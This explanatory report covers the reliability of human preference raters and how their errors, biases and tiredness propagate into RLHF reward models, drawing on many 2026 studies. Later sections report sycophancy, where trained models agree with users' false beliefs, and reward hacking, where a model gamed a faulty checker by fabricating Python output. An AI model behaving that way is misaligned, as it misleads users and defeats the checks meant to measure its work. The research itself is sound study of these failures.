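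The raters should also report their mood each day, because without those reports a null result would be ambiguous, as it was in the weather surveys. Before the comparisons, the experimenters could remind half of each group that the previous week's work may have left them feeling low. If raters mistake their mood for a reaction to the answers, the reminder should shrink the effect, as the story about the room did in 1983. It may do little if distress creates a real desire for closeness.

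To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in how often raters choose validating answers, a study would need about 1,570 independent judgments in each condition. Judgments by the same rater aren't independent, so the real number would be higher, but a large labelling project could collect that many in days.

One week may be too short to test a hypothesis about sustained strain. Company records could show whether preferences change over months of exposure, but the most distressed workers may leave, and those who stay may be the least affected by the material. The mix of tasks could also change over those months.

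Even a clear effect wouldn't prove that the strained raters were wrong. Under the earlier test for matters of taste, a label is an error if the same person would have chosen differently when rested and attentive. But a distressed rater may understand what a grieving person wants to read better than a contented one does. The experimenters could check this by showing the same pairs to recently bereaved people and asking them again a few months later which answer would have helped.

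## How stable are people's preferences between AI answers?

Much of the evidence on tiredness and mood comes from people judging X-rays, translations or desserts, but a few studies from 2026 looked at people judging AI text. One of them tested whether people choose the same answer when they see the same pair again. If people nearly always made the same choice on different days, tiredness and mood could hardly be changing many labels, unless people were equally tired and in the same mood on both days.

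### The same pairs three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. The same AI model wrote both answers in a pair, but it had notes about the person's life and tastes when writing only one of them. People chose the answer they would rather receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

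The raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 pairs, a test–retest agreement of 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. Choosing at random each time would give 50% agreement on average.

To see what 68% implies, define a person's stable preference as the answer they would choose most often if they could judge the pair afresh many times. Suppose each label matches it with probability a, and the two occasions are independent. The labels agree if both match the stable preference or both miss it, so

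a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68

The solution is a = 0.80, so one label in five differs from what the same person would usually choose. Both labels match that usual choice 64% of the time, and both differ from it 4% of the time.

This calculation treats all pairs as equally difficult. If they aren't, the share of labels that miss must be higher. Let e be the chance of a miss on a given pair, with an average of m and a variance of V across pairs. Agreement of 68% then requires

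m(1 − m) = 0.16 + V

V can't be negative, so m is at least 0.20. At the other extreme, people might be certain about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the other 64%. Agreement would still be 68%, but 32% of the labels would miss the person's preference. It may not make sense to call these misses, since the person has no preference on those pairs.

With only 75 repeats, the 95% interval for agreement is about 57% to 77%. In the simple version of the calculation, that means 13% to 32% of labels could be wrong. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person contributed several pairs. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be chance, since its interval is −7 to 37 percentage points. If the difference is real, it suggests that lapses weren't the only problem, because a rater who isn't reading should be equally unreliable on both kinds of pair.

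The estimate of one in five also depends on ties. People had preferred one answer in all 75 pairs the first time, but they could choose "about the same" the second time, and this counted as a change. Across the whole study, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of the repeats were ties, they account for more than half of the 24 changes. Without the tie option, the people who chose it would presumably have returned to their first choice about half of the time. Agreement would then be 77%, and the estimate would fall to about one label in eight. Ties can cause much of the disagreement between different people. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and 63% of the disagreements among five of them were between a tie and a preference for one answer.

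Some people may have repeated their first choice in the retest because they remembered it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they were. Others' circumstances may have changed, which would make their preferences look less stable. For example, one question in the study came from someone with a presentation due the next day, and advice on when to prepare it would look different three days later.

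### Why retest agreement need not be a ceiling

Different people sometimes agree with each other about as often as these ten agreed with themselves. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. On the same pairs, people should on average agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, so the difference between the two results must come from the tasks, the treatment of ties or chance.

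The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how well any model trained on these labels could predict them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly compares its reward model's 72.8% accuracy with the 73.9% retest agreement for strong preferences. But the true ceiling is probably higher than either agreement figure. When labels match a stable preference 80% of the time, two labels agree only 68% of the time, because either one can differ from that preference. A model that always predicted the stable preference would match 80% of the labels. By the same calculation, the ceilings for these two datasets would be about 83% (if the experts shared one preference) and 85%. Both would be lower if some pairs were harder than others, but never lower than the agreement figures.

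### Choices people don't recognise

People may also fail to recognise a choice they made about a second ago, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between two faces. When the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to preference labels. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of their choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead.

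People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9% (95% interval 6% to 14%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One person had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

People can miss a swap even if their original choice wasn't arbitrary, because noticing the swap requires them to remember what they chose, whereas choosing only requires them to compare two texts in front of them. Someone could prefer A for good reasons, forget its wording as soon as it disappeared, and still choose A every time they saw the pair. Some people also noticed the swaps without objecting. Nine who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

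The explanations suggest that many choices did have reasons behind them. Wu used AI raters, with manual checks, to judge which answer each explanation fitted. Of the explanations for the 182 swaps that drew no objection, 71 were too vague to match to either answer (for example, "Good response. I like it"). Of the other 111, 69 fitted the answer the person had chosen and 42 fitted the one shown in its place.

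People in the experiment wrote 42 specific explanations for choices they hadn't made, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence for a label. The experiment doesn't show how many ordinary labels are wrong, because rating software doesn't normally swap people's choices. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, which measured the damage wrong labels do but not how common they are. Finding out whether the choices people failed to recognise are unstable would require showing them the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future research.

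Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Because this figure compares different people's choices, both honest disagreement and error lower it, so it isn't necessarily more worrying than the unnoticed swaps.

### Answers without opinions

Some choices may be unstable because the person has no preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when asked months apart. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that preference data contains many non-attitudes.

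A search of PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, found 44 cases where someone had scored an identical answer from the same model at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have noticed a different quality each time.

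These cases show that people can be very inconsistent, but not how often they are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. The classifications are also judgments about what people could plausibly have an opinion on. Someone who finds a greeting perfectly adequate might rate it 50 one day and 100 the next without changing their mind. As with severity, asking people to compare two greetings would avoid this problem.

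Ghafouri and colleagues also examined pairs of requests that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. The pairs came from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. In one pair, about finding security weaknesses in an app, 22% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were nearly equal, at 48 and 49. In another pair, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people scored the versions that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Although a similar share of people were inconsistent on each pair, their inconsistencies cancelled out like random error for the app, whereas the change in wording shifted the average for the reactor.

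### Who is removed with the inconsistent raters?

A developer might remove inconsistent raters to try to reduce error. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing them from the *PluriHarms* ratings flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests.

To measure inconsistency, they sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated the variance of each person's scores within a theme rather than across repeated items. They then divided this by the variance expected in an equally large random selection of that person's scores. A ratio near 0 means that the person scored everything in the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that their scores varied as much within the theme as across the dataset.

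But requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. A question about how a school records grades averaged 28, and one about what personal details the school keeps on pupils averaged 51. Someone whose scores reflect this difference gets a higher ratio than someone who gives every question about pupils' records a 60, although the first person may be the better judge.

The ratio can also make lenient people look inconsistent. Suppose five requests on a dangerous theme have true harm scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five on a mild theme have scores of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. A strict rater adds 30 points to each score and a lenient rater subtracts 30, but scores stop at the ends of the scale. Each rater would give the same scores again if asked.

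| Rater | Scores on the dangerous theme | Scores on the mild theme | Average inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 0.08 |
| Lenient | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.23 |

The lenient rater's ratio is nearly three times as high only because the scale limits how high the strict rater's scores can go and how low the lenient rater's can go. In the real data, the half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and raters' ratios and average scores had a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgments, but part of the correlation could come from the limits of the scale.

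The published figure of 18.6% probably combines two separate comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each request scored above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels of all raters on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels from the less consistent half differed on 11. Together, these make 28 requests, or 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half would then flip 11% of verdicts. The dataset's makers also chose requests that people disagree about, and verdicts on those are easier to flip than most.

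If filtering removed only error, the two halves should have had similar average scores, unless the errors were mostly in one direction. Random clicking would pull scores towards 50. But if the more consistent half averaged 70, two-thirds of the other half's scores would have to be random to make its average 13 points lower. That seems unlikely, since most raters' scores varied less within themes than a random selection would. The filter therefore probably removes many people with a more lenient view of harm and some careless ones.

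These people don't form an obvious demographic group, since age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. But people who share a lenient view can still be a group whose opinion counts. In *PluriHarms*, traits such as education and experience of toxic content did help explain disagreements about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

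Removing people who disagree with their colleagues raises the same problem. The study of 120 answer pairs began with six annotators but excluded one because that person agreed less with the other five (0.49) than those five agreed with each other (0.56). That annotator may have been careless or just had different tastes.

A better filter would show raters some of the same items again on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Even 20 would give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency, since someone whose true test–retest agreement is 68% would typically give the same answer on 10 to 17 of them. With so few repeats, a developer could identify raters who are practically guessing but couldn't rank the rest.

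### A steady average from unsteady people

Developers train reward models on many thousands of labels, so the pooled preferences may matter more than any one person's consistency. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 students and researchers compare AI answers with the same advertisement placed before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The comparisons covered 258 conversations, first with the advertisement unmarked and then with it labeled as sponsored.

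To test whether the overall preferences were repeatable, Ai and colleagues split the conversations randomly into two halves. They estimated a preference score for each of the four positions in each half, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. They then correlated the two sets of scores and adjusted for each half containing only half the data. The result is called split-half reliability, and 1 would mean perfect agreement. Over 100 random splits, it was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones.

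Averages can be this stable even when individual labels aren't. Suppose people actually prefer an advertisement at the end to one at the front in 70% of conversations, and one label in five is wrong. The end will then be labelled as better in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of conversations, which understates the preference but gets its direction right. Each half has 129 conversations, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the end will nearly always win in both halves.

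Such high reliability is easier to reach for four positions than for individual answers. People clearly disliked advertisements at the front, and one score far below the other three can produce a high correlation by itself. Individual choices were much harder to predict. The best model Ai and colleagues tested, trained on these human judgments, correctly predicted whether a person would choose A, B or a tie only 51% of the time for labelled advertisements and 56% for unlabelled ones.

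High split-half reliability also doesn't rule out bias. Ai and colleagues split the data by conversation, not by rater, so the same 12 people could contribute to both halves. Any bias they shared would appear in both and make the average look more dependable. Comparing six raters with the other six would show whether the result depended on who was judging, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that all 12 had. If everyone had worked while exhausted, for example, the reliability could be just as high.

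None of these studies measured tiredness or mood, so nobody knows how much either contributes to the instability. Researchers could test the effect of tiredness by repeating pairs when raters are known to be rested or tired. Suppose rested raters match their stable preferences 80% of the time and tired raters 75%. Two rested sessions would then agree on 68% of pairs, and a rested and a tired session on 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 3,900 repeated pairs for each comparison, roughly fifty times as many as in the three-day retest. Such a test could miss a shift towards preferring longer answers, which might change which answer wins without making raters much less consistent.

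## When do rater errors reach the trained model?

If one label in five differs from what the rater would usually choose, as the three-day retest suggested, a reward model trained on 100,000 labels learns from about 20,000 wrong ones. It may still score answers well, because the number of errors matters less than whether they favour the same kind of answer.

### Errors in all directions

Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, so that the true gap between the scores is 1. A hundred labels will rarely split exactly 73 to 27, and the fitted gap will typically be off by about 0.23. With 10,000 labels, it will be off by about 0.02. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, and a reward model that pools judgments from many similar pairs reduces it in much the same way.

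Random error also has an effect that more labels don't remove. If raters press the wrong button on 20% of pairs, regardless of the answers, a 73% preference appears as 64% and the fitted gap settles at 0.57. Extra labels only make the estimate of 0.57 more precise. A still scores higher than B as long as raters reverse fewer than half of the labels.

Reward models look very tolerant of random labeling errors if researchers measure only accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels had been reversed. However, the errors reduced the models' overconfidence on one dataset, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were wrong.

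Random errors that hardly affect a reward model's accuracy can apparently still make the finished AI model worse, at least when the number of labels stays the same. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small language model directly on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some of them at random. A reward model then judged its answers against those of the same model trained on unaltered labels. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels reversed, the win rate was 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

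### When raters notice less

If every rater's sensitivity k drops from 2 to 1, every gap in the reward model halves. How strongly the finished model favours the better answer depends on the gap divided by the constant in the closeness penalty (β in the formula for policy optimisation, λ in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk). Halving every gap therefore has the same effect as doubling λ. A developer who tunes λ by looking at the results could undo the damage without knowing that the raters were tired.

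One value of λ can't undo a loss of sensitivity that affects only some prompts. Suppose that raters judge coding questions when fresh and long legal questions at the end of the shift, and that the better answer is one unit better in both cases. The reward model learns a gap of 2 for code and 1 for law. If the two answers start out equally likely and λ is 0.5, perfect optimization would produce a model that gives the better coding answer 98% of the time and the better legal answer 88%. Lowering λ would help with law, but it would also push the coding answers further from the starting model than the developer intended.

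The reward model cannot detect rater errors because the standard preference model treats all annotators alike, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

Some training algorithms partly compensate for rater errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt. GRPO subtracts the answers' average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This division cancels any uniform compression of the scores within a prompt, but it also magnifies whatever noise is left, which would be relatively large for the legal questions.

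Lapses shrink large score gaps more than small ones. With a lapse rate of 0.10, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.89, but a gap of 4 shrinks to 2.65, so the reward model underestimates how bad the worst answers are.

Low sensitivity does more harm when raters are also biased towards some feature, because k multiplies the difference in quality but not the bias. Suppose A is half a unit better than B, but B is longer and raters have a bias of 0.75 towards longer answers. With a k of 2, they pick A 56% of the time. With a k of 1, they pick it only 44% of the time, because the same bias now outweighs the difference in quality. More labels would then only make the reward model more likely to score B higher.

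### A shift that survives any number of labels

Raters' conditions can also give them new preferences, such as the taste for immediate emotional validation that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect in distressed raters. To trace such a shift through training, they use f, the fraction of labels from raters in the altered state, and δ, how much more likely these raters are to choose the favoured type of answer.

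Take two equally good answers, only one of which is of the favoured type. Without the shift, raters would choose it 50% of the time. If f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, the share of labels in its favour is

0.50 + fδ = 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

A reward model that fits this share exactly gives the favoured answer a higher score, by

Δr = ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

Policy optimisation then reweights the answers. Under the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(score / λ). With λ at 0.1, the shift multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

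exp(Δr / λ) = exp(0.12 / 0.1) = exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3

If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the favoured one 77% of the time. Training has amplified the raters' lean of three percentage points to 27.

The result of this calculation doesn't depend on the number of labels. With a million labels instead of a thousand, we could measure the 53% more precisely, and the reward model would fit it more closely.

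Nearly all of the growth comes from λ. If λ were 1, the model would give the favoured answer 53% of the time, exactly as often as the raters chose it. A smaller λ exaggerates every preference in the reward model, including the sound ones, which limits the damage when the answers aren't equally good. For example, if the favoured answer is worse and unaffected raters would choose it only 38% of the time, the shift raises this to 41%. With λ at 0.1, the trained model's use of the answer then rises from 0.7% to 2.6%. The shift matters mostly when answers are nearly tied in quality, though on questions of tone a great many may be.

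The values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for preference raters. Only their product matters here, so 60% of labels shifted by 0.05 would have the same effect as 20% shifted by 0.15. If the product were 0.01 instead of 0.03, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.5. If some conditions pushed raters towards validation and others away from it, the shifts could cancel out entirely.

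Evidence suggests that raters share at least one lasting preference of this kind. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour answers that are more probable under a base model not yet trained for chat, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfectly estimated reward can therefore still favour conventional answers, and collecting more data doesn't change that. This is a trait of people in general, and tiredness or distress isn't needed to explain it.

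### How 1,000 raters can count as 48

Raters who work for the same company may share a schedule, a manager and a run of upsetting prompts, so their errors may be alike. Statisticians describe the likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if teammates' labels resemble each other no more than strangers' labels do, and 1 if teammates always agree. For teams of n people who each supply one label, the design effect is

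1 + (n − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of raters by it gives the number of independent raters who would be equally informative. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 with a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are worth about 48 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth five, one for each team.

Correlation among raters does not change the expected shift, but it makes the estimate less precise. In the worked example, raters choose the favoured answer 53% of the time on average whether ρ is 0 or 0.2. The standard error of that figure is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters, and about 7 with the equivalent of 48. A developer looking for a shift of three points might just detect it in the first case but would be very unlikely to in the second.

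Correlated errors can also skew a dataset when there is no shift on average. If each team's mood is as likely to favour one type of answer as the other, the moods will cancel out over hundreds of teams but probably not over five. With a standard error of 7 points, a 7-point skew could easily arise by chance, and the reward model would learn it as a preference. Adding people to the same teams barely helps. Increasing each team to 400 people would raise the effective number only from 48 to 49, while using ten teams of 200 would raise it to 96.

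As with f and δ, nobody has measured ρ among preference raters. Studies of other clustered human data have found substantial correlations, including in answers about attitudes, but it's hard to say how well those findings apply to comparisons of AI answers.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Researchers deliberately corrupt a reward model's training labels to find out how much error it can tolerate. Wu, who also ran the experiment in which people overlooked swaps of their own choices, trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset after reversing a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones, on 8,552 pairs whose labels Wu did not change.

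A reward model with 86 million parameters lost half its margin when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and one with 2 billion lost half when 32.6% were wrong. If a reward model fitted the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, reversing a quarter of the labels would halve even the smallest margins, and larger margins would halve with fewer reversals. The smaller model's result is consistent with this, but the larger model kept more of its margin than the formula allows, so the formula is only a rough guide to how a real reward model behaves.

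Accuracy understated how much reversed labels changed the smaller model. With 10% of labels reversed, the model disagreed with its cleanly trained counterpart about which answer was better on 11% of the test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Some of the changed judgments must have corrected the counterpart's mistakes, which is why accuracy fell so little. The drop was 2.5 points with 20% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy fell to the level of chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

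Noisier labels also made the models favor longer answers more strongly. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. A model trained on pure noise still tended to rank longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). So random errors by raters can leave a reward model with a systematic preference, because a superficial cue still affects its scores when the labels contain little information about quality.

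Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, choosing them by how easily a reward model could tell the pairs apart. Most of the signal survived when the reversed pairs were the easiest to separate, but almost none did when they were the closest. In the second case, the smaller model disagreed with its counterpart trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as after training on pure noise (44%). Raters are also least reliable on close pairs, and their errors there are hardest to find. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even someone who knows the true gap d has a probability of at least 1/(1 + exp(|d|)) of misjudging whether it was reversed. That minimum is 2% for a gap of 4 and 38% for a gap of 0.5.

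To see whether bad scores lead to bad answers, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model picked from up to 64 of them, and Wu graded its picks with the clean reward model. The clean model's own picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. This gain was smaller for models trained on worse labels and vanished at 50% corruption.

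Every corrupted model nevertheless gave its own choices higher scores as N grew, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, even if the scores are meaningless. A developer who watches only the reward model's score will see progress either way.

The grading favours the clean model because that model in effect graded its own work, and it can't detect errors that were already in the dataset. There were probably many, since the dataset's researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of pairs. Best-of-N also only selects among answers that a model already gives, whereas full policy optimisation changes the model and may produce high-scoring answers that the original would almost never have written.

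### How raters differ from random swaps

The corruption in these experiments is in one way harsher than inattention. A rater who guesses is right half the time, so raters would have to guess on about a third of all pairs to reverse 16.3% of labels. Among crowd workers sorting pictures, even the worst lapses were limited to a few people and were usually short. The targeted test is harsher still, because it reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, whereas a tired rater would guess on them.

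In another way, random swaps understate the harm from rater errors. They don't depend on what the answers contain, while a tired or distressed rater may err in favour of answers that are long, confident or sympathetic. Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake in simulations where they knew the true preference, and measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one. The angle was about 0.15 with correct labels. It averaged 0.383 when 10% to 40% of labels were reversed at random, and 0.591 when the reversals depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

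Egashira and colleagues trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using an automatic checker instead of human raters to determine the reward, and gave the checker various faults. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. A fault that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Faults that rewarded wrong answers were worse. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", one of the models learned to begin with it, still did the sums mostly correctly, and stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer that contained "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen.

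Raters who share a liking for some feature have a similar but much milder effect to a checker that always rewards it. The comparison suggests that the danger depends on what a model has to do to supply the feature. A model can open with a sentence of sympathy and still give good advice, but if the easiest way to please raters is to agree with a user who is wrong, the answer has to get worse.

A systematic shift in labels can also be harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on seven levels of preference, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The models learn thresholds that determine how large a gap in scores each level represents. Moving every label by one level left the average result on a standard test between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels, because the thresholds absorbed the change. A rater's severity cancels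 within a pair in a similar way. However, the thresholds apply to all answers alike, so they couldn't absorb a shift that raised only the sympathetic ones.

### From raters' bias to flattery

The best-studied case of a shared bias growing during training is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users who are wrong. Earlier research found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such a preference makes the trained model more sycophantic.

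Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share s of its answers. If the optimisation is weak, meaning that λ is large, the share changes by approximately

s(1 − s) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers) / λ

Sycophancy grows if the reward model scores agreement higher on average than correction, and shrinks if it scores correction higher. In the worked example, the starting model agrees with the false belief half the time (s = 0.5), the average scores differ by 0.12 in favor of agreement, and λ is 1, so the share of agreeing answers rises by three percentage points. The same bias has little effect on a model that already knows the right answer and sticks to it. If the starting model agrees only 2% of the time, the share rises by about a quarter of a point.

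Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. A few answers that agree with the user and score extremely well can increase sycophancy, even if such answers score worse on average.

Counting raters' choices is an unreliable way to predict whether optimisation will make a model more or less sycophantic. The direction depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged across pairs, so a few lopsided pairs can outweigh many mild ones. For example, raters might prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and only 1% of the time in a tenth, where that answer is dangerously wrong. They would choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds would be slightly negative, so weak optimisation would make the model less sycophantic.

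Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made answers to these questions more sycophantic as N grew, and answers to the others less sycophantic. The scores used to group the questions came from a different model's answers, so this result did not simply follow from the grouping.

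This confirms that biased scores lead to biased answers. It is less certain that human bias causes the biased scores, because a reward model might score a false answer higher simply because it fails to detect that the answer is false. Reward models also scored correction higher on most of the questions, so the human bias, if that is the cause, is far from universal.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters sometimes reward agreement with a mistaken belief because they share it. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as users do when they click a thumbs-up button. They haven't tested this conjecture.

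A bias can also grow more harmful after the labels have been collected. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a feature that earns reward in the preference data but isn't part of what makes an answer acceptable. If the long answers in the data were also the careful ones, rewarding length would have looked sensible. Once a model can write long answers carelessly, the same reward favours worse answers. The paper constructs a simple case in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward predicted acceptability in training.

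### Over-optimisation with tireless raters

A reward model's score can diverge from true quality even if the raters are perfect. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount, the smaller models' scores kept rising during optimisation after the gold model's score had started to fall. The smaller models were accurate on ordinary answers, but optimisation produced unusual ones.

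Developers often respond by repeating the process with new labels on the improved model's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. With one round, the gold score collapsed once training had moved the model far from its starting point. Each further round brought the reward model's score and the gold score closer together, but the gains tapered off after the third, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

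Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original language model each time was also safest. Models that continued from an over-optimised predecessor were hard to recover, so an early error can persist after the reward model that caused it is replaced.

Fatigue did not affect the gold model, and its preferences were the truth by definition, so new rounds of labeling corrected errors that came from having too few labels. If human raters share a bias, new rounds should bring the reward model closer to the biased preference. They would help only if the raters' condition changed between rounds, because pooling the labels would then average over the different conditions.

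These experiments also show that real training can stop far short of the ideal solution used in the worked example. Wolf and colleagues set the penalty constant to 0.0001. With that value, the formula would turn a score difference of 0.12 into a factor of exp(1,200), a number with more than 500 digits. The trained model gets nowhere near that factor because training stops after 6,000 steps. The factor of 3.3 in the worked example is also what an ideal optimiser would eventually reach, and a model that stops training early may move only part of the way there.

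### What a wrong model of the rater costs

A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry formula to tired people's choices uses a slightly wrong model of how they choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. They studied learning from people's actions, in tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft, but the mathematics also covers choices between two answers.

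Their first result is that the inferred reward can be badly wrong however close the assumed model is to the person's real behaviour. The example that proves this is contrived, though, because the person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

The second result rules such cases out with a smoothness condition. Roughly, raising the reward of an option must never make the person less likely to choose it. Under this condition,

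expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the real and assumed choices

where c measures how sharply choices respond to the reward, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that the closeness penalty uses. In the worked example, the assumed rater picks the favoured answer 50% of the time and the real ones pick it 53% of the time, a divergence of 0.0018. For choices near 50%, c is about 0.25, so the squared error can be at most about 0.0144. The actual error of 0.12, squared, is 0.0144. The shift in the example therefore does about as much damage to the reward as a deviation of its size can do.

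The guarantee covers only the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues note that they can't bound how well a system will perform when it optimises that reward, because some environments magnify small errors. A small λ also magnifies them, as the step from 0.12 to a factor of 3.3 shows.

Some wrong assumptions do much more harm than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that are wrong about which options a person had. Some of these mistakes are harmless, but in the most extreme case the learner treats the feedback the person chose as the worst available and moves towards the opposite of what the person wants.

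In *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner inferred rewards from people with various known irrationalities, such as looking only a few steps ahead. When the learner knew which irrationality a person had, the quality of its inferences varied fairly little, and some irrationalities even helped. When it instead assumed ordinary noisy rationality, that assumption did far more harm than the irrationalities themselves. By the same logic, a developer who knew exactly how tired raters choose might lose little by using their labels.

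## Can statistics correct for the rater?

To make good use of tired raters' labels, a developer needs to know how tired raters choose, and can't learn this from the labels alone. The simplest preference datasets contain only prompts, pairs of answers and choices. A statistical correction also requires a record of who made each choice and when. Several raters must judge some of the same items, and each rater should judge some items twice or rate gold items with known ratings. The developer has to spread these checks across the session, because checks in the first ten minutes can't show how raters choose in the sixth hour.

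### Two raters and a falling average

Scores show the problem most simply. Ana scores one batch of answers in the morning and gives it an average of 6.0 out of 10. In the afternoon she scores a second batch and gives it 5.0. If the first batch is better by x points and Ana has become harsher by a points, then

x + a = 1

and every way of dividing the point between x and a fits her scores equally well.

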